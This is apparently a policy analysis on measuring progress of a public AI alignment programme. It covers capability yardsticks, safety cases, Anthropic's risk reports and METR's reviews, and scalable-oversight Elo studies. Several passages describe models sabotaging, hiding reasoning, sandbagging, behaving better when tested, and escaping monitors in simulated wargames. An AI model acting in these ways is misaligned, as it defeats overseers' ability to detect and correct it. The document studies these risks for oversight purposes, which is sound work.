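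Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared four measures of capability, including Epoch's own index and METR's time horizon, and found acceleration in three. Those three give heavy weight to programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers have concentrated their training. A public programme concerned with persuasion or biological weapons should not assume that the frontier has moved at the same speed in those areas.

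Testers must also run the models in comparable ways. Anthropic's chart of AECI scores includes OpenAI's models, but Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal set-up and OpenAI's in the public one. Under those conditions, the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra (176.4) and Fable 5.2 (179.4) is too small to show which is ahead. A clause should fix the tools, running time and budget each model gets.

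The time horizon would be a sensible main measure because its unit has a plain meaning, and a composite index could serve as a check. If the lag shrinks by one measure and grows by the other, the judge should report that the evidence does not show progress.

### Why training compute is a poor substitute

Regulators like training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, because they can count it easily and know it before the model exists. A common approximation is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with a trillion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens would need about 1.2 × 10^26 operations.

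That would put it just above the 10^26 threshold in two American state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Yet Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had used less, including some that advanced the frontier. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic has been asking since June for a threshold of 10^25. Even a lower threshold would share the underlying weakness, which is that better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability. OpenAI's GPT-5 had already used less pretraining compute than its predecessor, according to an Epoch AI estimate in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

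Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* argues that different uses of compute contribute unequally to capability, and that tools such as web search add capability after training. It still credits compute with advantages that many other approaches lack. For a public programme, compute works well as a trigger for testing after very large training runs, but a small run is no reason to skip a test.

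### The dispute over perplexity

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

and the perplexity is e raised to that power. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2. Lower is better. Developers usually measure it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a vast body of text, and they call the log-perplexity at that point the pretraining loss.

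In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published by OpenAI on 22 November 2026, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed log-perplexity as a common measure for the industry. On a test set from OpenAI's code, it had fallen from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models. He mainly argues that ordinary tests keep being replaced, while log-perplexity has stayed informative since GPT-2 and tends to improve before anyone knows what new abilities will follow. He expects more transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, and wants developers to agree on a limit that none will cross until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring AI.

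Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed the idea on OpenAI's behalf on 30 November, in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, which could loosen as safety methods improve. They consider perplexity, "used alongside other evaluations", the most promising basis for setting these limits. Passing the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor the models. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki had not named a first limit or a date.

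Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), welcoming OpenAI's openness and publishing Anthropic's own figures. He called pretraining loss an excellent research tool with serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The most important drawback is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks and receive rewards for doing them well. He illustrated this by comparing loss with AECI scores.

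| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which was much more capable.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could make their loss look worse with almost no harm to their business, since customers do not buy models for their pretraining loss. His third is that a cap would push companies towards smaller pretrained models with much heavier reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. As evidence that this would be less safe, he cites automated audits of four recent Claude models, in which misbehaviour scores fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. This evidence is weak because it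 covers only four models, and the largest was also the best at recognising that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better for that reason.

OpenAI's side has a good answer to the third objection. A stronger pretrained model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down, which makes it harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts this but thinks the models used as monitors can improve at the same pace. Neither company has shown which danger is greater.

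A funder can rule out perplexity as the main measure without settling that argument. Perplexity ranks GPT-4.5 ahead of the more capable o3. It also barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, as Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* observes, so a government relying on it would have seen almost no progress at the frontier during the nearly three years in which reasoning models arrived. But Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's figure had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than before, and the Epoch index showed no comparable jump.

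Nobody can compare the two companies' figures either. The first Claude model, from March 2023, has a loss of 0.313 on Anthropic's test set, while OpenAI's best internal model in November 2026 scored 0.732 on OpenAI's own. A lower loss normally indicates a better model, but nobody believes that Claude 1 is the better of these two. Pachocki lists this problem among the weaknesses of his proposal. He also notes that the measure omits later training, is far from any practical task, and has an unknown floor below which no model can go. A common test set would help with comparison between companies. Until one exists, perplexity is most useful to a public programme as an early warning that a developer is building a much stronger model.

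### Saturation and rebasing

A test saturates when the best models get nearly everything right, so their scores no longer distinguish them. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of its original tasks took people eight hours or less, so METR issued Time Horizon 1.1, which added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. *METR time horizons now 10x year* reports that this raised the estimated pace of progress to about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. A funder that had written the old estimate into a contract would have been planning for slower progress than the new estimate indicates.

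Replacing a benchmark gets more expensive as models improve. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take over 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost more than a million dollars. At the present rate, the frontier would reach 272-hour tasks after another year, and timing people on 50 of those would take 27,200 hours. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% keeps a test useful for somewhat longer, because models too capable to be measured at the lower standard still fail often enough to be measured at the higher one.

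To rebase a yardstick, testers run the old and new tests on the same models and use the results to link the two scales. Suppose three models have time horizons of 4, 8 and 12 hours on the old tasks and 5, 10 and 20 hours on the new ones. The new scale reads 25% higher for the first two models. The third model doesn't fit this ratio, probably because the old test had too few tasks that were hard enough for it. The testers should multiply the old scores by 1.25 and discard the third model's old score. This method requires an old test that still works for several models, so the clause should trigger a replacement well before saturation, say when the best model passes 80% of the longest tasks.

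They also have to convert the safety range, S. If they raised C by 25% and left S unchanged, the lag would grow by more than a month at the current pace, and the programme could fail because the scale had changed. Where the evidence for S came from experiments on particular models, looking up those models on the new scale is better than relying on the conversion factor.

Control over these decisions should lie outside both the programme and the companies it studies. Outsiders cannot always check a developer's own measurements. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out, for example, that they cannot verify OpenAI's perplexity figures because the test set is the company's private code. METR is a stronger candidate than a developer because its money comes mainly from private philanthropy. However, it depends on the major AI companies for access,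 and The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that it also gets free computing credits from them. The AI Security Institute has the expertise and the access, but it also runs the Alignment Project, so it would be choosing how to measure its own results.

A technical body such as METR or the Institute could propose a new yardstick, and a national statistics office or public auditor could approve it. Developers and grantees could comment in public but not vote. The change should take effect only between reviews, with scores on both scales published for at least one review and earlier verdicts left unchanged. If the old test saturates before a replacement is ready, the judge can give only a minimum for the frontier, and the true lag may be longer than the measured one. The clause should require the judge to record that review as inconclusive, so that a programme cannot pass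 just because the test has saturated.

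## Requiring an accepted safety case for each new model generation

The hybrid criterion requires someone to decide whether each new model generation is safe, since the yardstick measures only capability. A generation is a model, or group of models, that beats its predecessors by an agreed margin on the chosen yardstick. In the usual proposal, the developer writes a safety case and an outsider accepts or rejects it. The closest existing series is the risk reports Anthropic has published on its models since 2025, several of which METR has reviewed.

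### What goes into a safety case

Energy, petrochemical and transport companies once demonstrated safety by following design rules. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024), accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s made critics doubt that following rules forced companies to think through what could go wrong with their own systems. When a safety case is required, a system counts as unsafe until its developer has argued convincingly that it is safe. The argument has to concern outcomes, so showing that the developer followed best practice isn't enough.

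A safety case has a main claim, arguments for it, evidence for the arguments, and a context in which they hold. In an example from Buhl and colleagues, the claim is that a model has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The context is a chatbot that anyone with a free account can use, while an AI assistant watches for misuse and alerts staff. The argument is that experts have identified the capabilities a model would need to cause such an event, and that this model lacks them. The evidence includes test results, reports from outsiders who tried to make the model misbehave, and a forecast of how far users could improve it after release. This case would not cover the same model running a company's servers, because that is a different context.

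The example is an inability argument, in which the developer claims that the model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. Clymer and colleagues distinguish three other kinds, in which the developer argues that safeguards would stop the model (control), that the model would not try (trustworthiness), or that credible AI advisers judge it safe (deference). Real safety cases combine these kinds of argument.

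Critics say that good safety cases are so hard to write and review that they give false assurance. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do. In 2024, the AI Security Institute's *Safety cases at AISI* said that nobody could yet write a full case for models much more advanced than those of the time, because the methods it would rely on were still open research problems. A public alignment programme exists partly to solve those problems, so acceptance of a case is a plausible test of the programme's success.

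### From trigger to expiry

Requiring an accepted safety case for every new frontier model leaves most of the procedure open. The table compares one possible set of rules with Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective July 2026).

| Question | A rule for a public programme | Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a new case? | A model beats the last one with an accepted case by the agreed margin, or a year passes | A report every three to six months, plus a separate analysis for a significantly more capable release or a significantly riskier internal model |
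| Who writes it? | The developer | The company's own specialists |
| Who may reject it? | A named panel with no stake in the result | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Must acceptance precede use? | Yes, for wide internal use and for release | For internal models, the analysis may follow up to 30 days after the company has identified the higher risk |
| When does it lapse? | After a year, after a material change, or when an important premise turns out to be false | No fixed expiry, but the next report reviews changes and deviations |

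The margin that triggers a new safety case should be measured from the last model with an accepted case. If it were measured from the previous model, a developer could release five models in a row, each exceeding the one before by slightly less than the margin, and never have to write a new case.

Requiring safety cases too often can lower their quality. Until October 2024, Anthropic's policy called for a full assessment every three months. The company extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had pushed its teams to test frequently rather than thoroughly. Outside review also takes time. METR spent about ten weeks on its first review of an Anthropic report, which is more than half the interval between generations if a new one arrives every four months. The panel would need funding for enough staff to review two cases at once.

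Whether acceptance must come before internal use is the most contentious of these choices. The best reason to require this is in Anthropic's own policy. The company expects the danger of sabotage by a misaligned model to arise first inside AI companies, where a model could influence its successors' training and the evidence about their safety. The objection is that nobody can write a good safety case for a model before people have used it. A drafter can address both concerns by allowing a small group to test the model in isolation under a short preliminary case, and requiring the full case before anyone uses it widely or for AI research. Anthropic has taken a step in this direction. It will now wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports.

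If a research funder's panel rejects a safety case, that model generation counts as a failure under the programme's criterion, but the funder can't stop the company from releasing the model. A regulator could ban the release on the same verdict. In both cases, the panel should pay capable people to attack the safety case, because failing to find a flaw is weak evidence unless the searchers were competent and wanted to find one. The case must count as accepted only if the panel explicitly accepts it.

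Safety cases should lapse when their premises fail, as they sometimes do. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in one of its classifiers, the automated filters that block dangerous requests. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that the company retroactively worsened its rating for the risk of chemical and biological weapons as a result. Under an expiry rule, any accepted case that relied on that filter would have lapsed the day the gap was discovered, and the programme's past scores would have needed correcting.

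### Anthropic's reports and their reviewers

Anthropic began with a pilot report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which it published in October 2025, about five months after releasing Claude Opus 4. The report covered that model and its successor, Opus 4.1. Anthropic concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. It examined nine routes to sabotage, such as poisoning the training data of future models, and relied throughout on three claims: that Opus 4 often failed at complex tasks requiring more than tens of minutes of independent work, that it could not reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks, and that it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next.

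METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low but found the claim about hidden reasoning too strong. METR thought a model could learn to pursue a bad aim without ever writing about it, especially if training had penalised writing about it. Anthropic at first told METR that this kind of training pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised its report. METR also doubted that Anthropic could rule out that Opus 4 recognised safety tests and behaved better in them. An earlier version of the review listed six significant issues and the final version listed three, so the outside review improved the case as well as assessing it.

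Anthropic published its next sabotage report, on Opus 4.6, on 10 February 2026. Its policy at the time required a case about misalignment only once a model had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. The company judged that Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but explained that it wrote the report anyway because ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and more subjective (Anthropic, 2026). It again rated the risk very low, partly because of its security and monitoring. In a March review, METR (2026) compared the report with its own time-horizon measurements, unreleased tests and some non-public material from Anthropic.

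A broader risk report from the same month got a less favorable review. In it, Anthropic argued that there was also very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR published the review in May, in an original version and an updated one that took account of changes Anthropic was planning to make. This is the closest the series comes to a rejected safety case. METR had no power to withdraw the model, which had by then been on sale for three months.

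In April 2026 Anthropic issued an alignment risk update for Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that it gave only to selected organisations. Anthropic rated the risk very low, but higher than for its earlier models. It considered Mythos Preview the best aligned model it had released, but thought the model probably posed the greatest alignment risk, because people give more capable models harder work and more freedom. A funder who tracked only measured misbehaviour would have recorded an improvement, even though Anthropic judged that the risk had risen.

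Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) mainly covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2, and raises the misalignment rating from "very low" to "low". Its central claims are that these models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage from most other kinds of misalignment. Anthropic bases the claim about hidden misalignment on its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models badly, an analysis of how it trained these models, and its alignment tests. It considers none of these four kinds of evidence decisive, and says two of them make hidden misalignment only "somewhat unlikely".

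METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. One way to cross it is for AI to make the company's models improve twice as fast as they otherwise would. If computing power and better algorithms normally combine to produce a ninefold gain in a year, doubling the pace would produce an 81-fold gain. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

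Five days later Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. According to the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, that model probably had not met it. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. In late November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and postponed the start of training for its next one from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its safety progress by then.

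Outsiders have found it harder to check the evidence as the stakes have risen. In 2025 METR thought Anthropic's redactions to the pilot report were small and justified. Anthropic made far heavier redactions to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the study of research speed mentioned earlier. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended these redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that the details were commercially sensitive and could have shown other companies how to go faster. That is a serious reason to withhold the details from the public but no reason to withhold them from a panel with security clearance, so a clause should give the panel everything the company's own decision-makers see.

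### Commitments that depend on competitors

Anthropic's original policy was close to a hybrid criterion. As described in GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, whatever other companies did. The February 2026 rewrite dropped that promise. Anthropic's reason was that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful ones lose their ability to do safety research at the frontier.

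Anthropic's current policy commits it to delaying "highly capable" models, those that cross the automated research threshold, in two cases. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will hold its own back until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their level of protection, and delay until it can. Neither commitment applies in the situation that seems most likely, where several companies are close together and some are less careful. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, and the November delay shows that it sometimes will.

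The same phrase determines when outside review is compulsory. Anthropic must get a full external review if a report covers a highly capable model and is so heavily redacted that readers can't judge its conclusions. Otherwise it only aims to seek one, though the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's board, can demand it. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the Trust had not done so for the August report. The November announcement leaves it unclear whether any model now counts as highly capable, because the company met the threshold through its expected pace of progress. Anthropic also wrote the threshold, reworded it in April and July, and decided in November that the company had met it. A public programme should have someone other than the developer write the threshold, and should keep the wording fixed between reviews.

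A public safety case should not rely on the argument that a model adds little danger because its rivals are just as dangerous, whether or not that argument is a good guide for a company. Such a model is still outside the safety range. Anthropic's policy partly reflects this by requiring the company to state the absolute risk as well, and by requiring its board and the Trust to approve any report in which the comparison with competitors plays a major role.

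### Why inability and past experience become weaker evidence

Inability arguments are attractive because they avoid the hardest question about a model, which is what its goals are. If the model can't sabotage anything, its goals hardly matter. These arguments also take fairly little work to test.

Arguments that a model is incapable of serious harm get weaker as models improve. In the 2025 pilot, Anthropic could cite a model that struggled with tasks longer than tens of minutes. A year later, the best public models were completing half of METR's tasks at lengths of up to 27 hours. Nobody could now defend the old claim for a frontier model, and in August 2026 Anthropic made the narrower claim that its models probably couldn't do much harm without anyone noticing. By then its best task-based tests for automated research had saturated, so they could no longer show what a model was unable to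 do.

Failed tests are also weaker evidence of inability than they look, because testers may not have brought out everything the model can do. For example, METR thought that Opus 4 might manage hour-long software tasks reliably in a very expensive set-up, such as one that ran it a thousand times and took the most common answer. A model might also fail on purpose. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 would gain little from this, since people give less work and less access to a model that seems weak. METR disagreed, because a misaligned model could have reasons to mislead researchers about the trend and wait for a better opportunity. METR did not think Opus 4 was doing this. But deliberate failure gets harder to rule out as models become more capable, so inability arguments get weaker as they become more important.

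Good behavior by earlier models may not be a reliable guide to how a new one will behave. If ten generations have behaved well, the eleventh probably will too, but the earlier models may have behaved well because they were too weak to gain anything by behaving badly. That explanation would not apply to a model capable enough to benefit from bad behavior. Anthropic's August report lists among its limitations the possibility that the relevant capabilities and tendencies change suddenly with scale.

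Even a perfect record is limited evidence of safety. Suppose every generation has the same chance p of failing badly, independently of the others. The chance of n clean generations in a row is then (1 − p)^n. If p were 18%, there would still be about a one in 20 chance of 15 clean generations in a row, so a record of that length can't rule out values of p up to about 18% at the usual 95% level of confidence. Lowering that limit to 2% would take 149 clean generations, or about 50 years at three a year. A safety case for a new model therefore has to rest mainly on evidence about that model.

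The safety case then has to rest on control and trustworthiness arguments, which depend on unfinished research and on evidence that is not yet routine to collect. For control, the panel would want to know how often the monitors catch sabotage by a model instructed to evade them. For trustworthiness, it would want evidence about the model's goals that holds even if the model can detect the test.

### Scores for a series of cases

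A yes or no for each generation gives a funder very little information between reviews. Three scores would show whether the programme is getting closer to accepted safety cases or further from them.

Coverage is the share of model generations with an accepted case, counting internal models and every frontier developer, including those that submit nothing. Anthropic's record shows how much internal models matter. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* lists three unreleased models, Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026. The August report covered only Model 2, and by 12 November Anthropic's policy page listed no later report. If each model was a new generation and a published report counted as an accepted case, coverage for those months would be one in three.

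Delay is the time from a model's first wide use to the acceptance of its safety case, and it should be zero or negative. Companies rarely publish the date of first internal use, so the table uses the public release date or, for the August report, the date up to which Anthropic described its models. Because these dates come after first internal use, the true delays are longer than those in the table.

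| Models and subject | Anthropic's report | METR's review | Delay until review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, sabotage | October 2025 | October 2025 | 5 months |
| Opus 4.6, sabotage | February 2026 | March 2026 | 1 month |
| Opus 4.6, automated research | February 2026 | May 2026 | 3 months |
| Models of 15 July 2026, automated research | August 2026 | November 2026 | Nearly 4 months |

Anthropic had finished training two more models by the time METR's judgement on the July models appeared. A four-month delay would be harmless when reviewing a bridge, but when a new generation of models arrives every four months, the reviewer is always judging the previous one.

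Reliance on inability is the share of routes to catastrophe for which the safety case would fail without its claims that the model cannot do something. For each route, the panel removes these claims and asks whether it would still accept the rest of the case. If a case covers nine routes, as the 2025 pilot did, and six fail this test, the score is 67%. A high score is no reason to reject a case today, because the inability claims may be true, but it is a warning that the case will not hold for the next few model generations. The funder can use the results to decide which replacements for those claims to pay for.

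The scores are only meaningful together. A developer could reduce its reliance on inability claims to zero by deleting them and submitting a weaker safety case, but the panel should then reject that case, which would lower coverage. None of the scores shows whether publicly funded research deserves credit for an accepted case.

### The annual nuclear stockpile assessment

The United States already regularly certifies dangerous systems that nobody can test in full. Every year the directors of its three nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, assess whether the weapons in the stockpile are still safe and reliable. The practice began in the 1990s, after the country stopped nuclear test explosions, and Congress later wrote it into law. The directors rely on computer models, experiments short of a nuclear explosion, and inspections of weapons taken from service.

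The assessors judge designs from their own laboratories, and the same lack of independence is the main weakness of a safety case written by an AI developer. The law compensates for this in several ways. Each director must have the assessment challenged by a red team of experts that includes people from the other laboratories. The commander of US Strategic Command, who would have to use the weapons, makes a separate assessment. The secretaries of defence and energy may add comments but must pass the reports unchanged to the president, who sends them on to Congress. Each director must also say whether the country needs to resume explosive testing to settle any doubt.

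AI developers should copy that last requirement by including in each safety case a signed statement on whether present methods are still good enough to judge the model. Anthropic came close to giving one in February, when it said that ruling out that its model had crossed its research threshold had become more subjective than it would like. In the nuclear process, the legislature would receive such an admission every year in the assessor's own words.

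The comparison is limited because AI systems change much faster than weapon designs. The laboratories mostly assess whether an old, well-understood weapon has deteriorated, and they can check their computer models against data from more than a thousand past explosions. An AI panel would have to assess a new system several times a year, with no record of past catastrophes to calibrate its judgement.

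### What the White House Accord's auditors will decide

Scripps News describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which several leading AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, as a commitment by the companies to police their own models. Any outside auditor under the accord would therefore be working within a system of self-regulation, which matters for any drafters who hope to use one to judge safety cases.

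Under self-policing, auditors can decide whether a company has the controls it promised and whether those controls work. They cannot decide whether a particular model is safe enough, set the tolerable level of risk, or block a training run or a release. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing by government agencies or independent organisations, which Scripps News described as going further than the Accord. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation with five elements, including risk assessments, embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI that improves itself. The legislation would also give someone the power to reject a safety case, because it would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

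An audit of controls cannot replace an accepted safety case, which has to be about outcomes, because a company could pass the audit with a model that nobody knows how to make safe. Anthropic's policy likewise provides for a yearly outside check on whether the company followed its own procedures, not on substantive outcomes. But auditors could supply evidence that a panel would struggle to get elsewhere. They could confirm that the monitoring described in a case is switched on, that the list of internal models is complete, and that the dates of first use are correct. A public programme should ask companies to let their auditors share these findings with its panel.

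### How small risks add up

Suppose a panel accepts the case for every generation, and each accepted case has a 2% chance of being wrong in a way that leads to a catastrophe. With a new generation every four months, there are 15 in five years. If the failures are independent, the chance of getting through all 15 is

0.98^15 ≈ 0.74.

A process that is right 98% of the time leaves a 2% risk of catastrophe per generation. That comes to nearly 6% a year, which is almost 600 times the specimen clause's limit of one in 10,000. Over five years, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about one in four.

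| Risk per generation | New generation every 4 months | New generation every 2 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 74% | 55% |
| 1% | 86% | 74% |
| 0.1% | 98.5% | 97% |

The percentages in the two right-hand columns are the chances of no failure in five years. When generations arrive twice as fast, each one can carry only about half the risk if the total is to stay the same. A fixed limit per generation therefore allows more risk per year as AI development speeds up, so a drafter should set the limit per year and divide it among the generations expected in that year. With 15 generations in five years, a 95% chance of no failure would require keeping the risk of each below about 0.34%.

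Assuming independence probably overstates the total risk. If all the cases rely on the same monitoring method, they tend to be right or wrong together. In the extreme case, there is a 2% chance that the method is worthless and every case is wrong, and a 98% chance that every case is right, so the chance of getting through five years without a wrong case is also 98%. This is not very reassuring, because comparing the cases would not reveal a flaw they all share.

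The assumption of a constant risk errs in the other direction. If the risk starts at 0.5% and each generation is 20% riskier than the last, the chance of no failure in five years is about 69%. That is lower than with a steady 2% risk, even though the first eight generations are each below 2%. The programme would look excellent for more than two years. Anthropic's ratings have moved in this direction, from very low to low in under a year, but verbal ratings can't be used in the formula. The clause should require every case to include a numerical risk estimate, even if it is only a rough figure or range.

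The panel's skill matters as much as the developers'. A failure rate of 2% could mean that one model in ten is unsafe enough to cause a catastrophe and the panel catches four in five of those. If the panel caught only three in five, the failure rate would double to 4%, and the chance of five clean years would drop from 74% to 54%.

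## Requiring the oversight gap to shrink

As inability arguments weaken, a safety case depends more on whether anyone would notice a frontier model misbehaving. A programme can test that directly, and a government could require the result to improve every year. Such a requirement is attractive because nobody has to certify that a model is safe. But a badly drafted rule would let a programme pass every year even if its overseers never became reliable.

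Scalable oversight is the supervision of AI systems by people or AI systems that are less capable than the ones they supervise. For example, a company that can't read all the code its best model writes might use an older, more trusted model to search the code for sabotage. Researchers hope these methods will keep working as the supervised models improve.

The simplest measure of the oversight gap is how often the overseer stops a frontier model when testers repeatedly tell it to get something harmful through. The rate alone isn't enough to explain a change, because with each new generation of AI, the supervised model gets better at hiding things and the models that help the overseer get better at finding them.

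### An Elo rating for each side

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, separated the two sides by borrowing the Elo rating from chess. They ran many contests between pairs of models and gave each model two ratings per task, one for overseeing and one for getting past an overseer. The chance that an overseer succeeds is then

P(success) = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

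where the gap is the overseen system's rating minus the overseer's. The 10 and the 400 are chess conventions.

The overseer succeeds about 9% of the time with a rating gap of 400, 24% with a gap of 200, and 50% with equal ratings. A programme that cut the gap from 400 to 200 in a year could truthfully report that it had halved the gap, even though its overseers still missed about three attempts in four.

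An overseer that closed the gap completely would still stop only half of attempts. It needs a rating about 380 points above the system's to stop 90%, and about 800 points above to stop 99%. The word "gap" is misleading because it suggests that the goal is zero. A rule that requires the gap to shrink by a percentage each year can never take it past zero, but a rule that requires it to shrink by a number of points can. The table compares the two rules, with negative numbers where the overseer has the higher rating.

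| Year | Gap, halved yearly | Overseer succeeds | Gap, cut by 300 points yearly | Overseer succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 9% | 400 | 9% |
| 1 | 200 | 24% | 100 | 36% |
| 2 | 100 | 36% | −200 | 76% |
| 3 | 50 | 43% | −500 | 95% |
| 4 | 25 | 46% | −800 | 99% |

### How the ratings depend on general capability

It would be convenient to predict the task gap from general capability, which is easier to track. As a rough measure of general capability, Engels and colleagues used a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They proposed that a model's task rating E depends on its general rating g in three stages:

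- E = E₁ when g is below g₁. The model is too weak to do the task, and becoming slightly more capable makes no difference, as with a toddler at chess.
- E = E₁ + α(g − g₁) when g is between g₁ and g₂. Here the task rating rises in a straight line, and the slope α is the number of task points gained for each general point.
- E = E₂ when g is above g₂. The model already does the task as well as anyone can. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, however clever they are.

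They checked this shape on a counting game where two players take turns adding between one and four to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The models wrote programs to play it, and their ratings showed both plateaus with a slope between them. The fit was looser among the weaker models, perhaps because votes on Chatbot Arena partly reflect which answers people like.

As their general capability rises, an overseer and the system it oversees can improve at different rates on the same task. Suppose the system gains one task point for every general point, while the overseer gains only half a point. If the system starts 200 general points ahead and both gain 200 general points a year, its general lead stays the same, but the gap on the task grows by 100 points a year.

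| Year | General gap | Overseer's task rating | System's task rating | Task gap | Overseer succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 1000 | 900 | −100 | 64% |
| 1 | 200 | 1100 | 1100 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 200 | 1200 | 1300 | 100 | 36% |
| 3 | 200 | 1300 | 1500 | 200 | 24% |

An official who tracked only a general capability index would report a constant gap, even though the overseers had gone from stopping most attempts to missing most of them. If the slopes were the other way round, the task gap would shrink by 100 points a year without any alignment research.

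In the example, a better monitoring set-up that adds 100 points to the overseer's rating raises the success rate, but after one year the rate is back where it started. A method that raises the overseer's slope to match the system's stops the decline for as long as both slopes last. The second improvement is far more valuable, but it takes several model generations to show up in the results, so a yearly test will tend to favour the first.

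Plateaus can mislead a funder too. While the frontier model is still too weak to attempt the task properly, overseers score very well, but they will lose those scores once it learns how. If overseers reach their upper plateau before frontier models do, the gap will widen with every new model until someone changes the task or the method.

### Four simulated games

Engels and colleagues then measured these slopes in four games that stand in for real oversight. In Mafia, a party game, five players try to identify a hidden opponent among them. In Debate, a judge reads three rounds of argument between two models and decides which is right. In Backdoor Code, a reviewer looks for a deliberate flaw in a computer program. In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop a fictional company's AI from escaping, while a third model narrates and decides the outcome. The researchers ran 50 wargames for each pairing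 of models.

They used the results to estimate how well nested oversight would work. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the whole chain's chance of success is the product of the chances for each step.

| Game | Which side gained more from general capability | Estimated success at a general gap of 400 |
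|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Overseers | 13.5% |
| Debate | Overseers | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Overseen systems | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Overseers | 9.4% |

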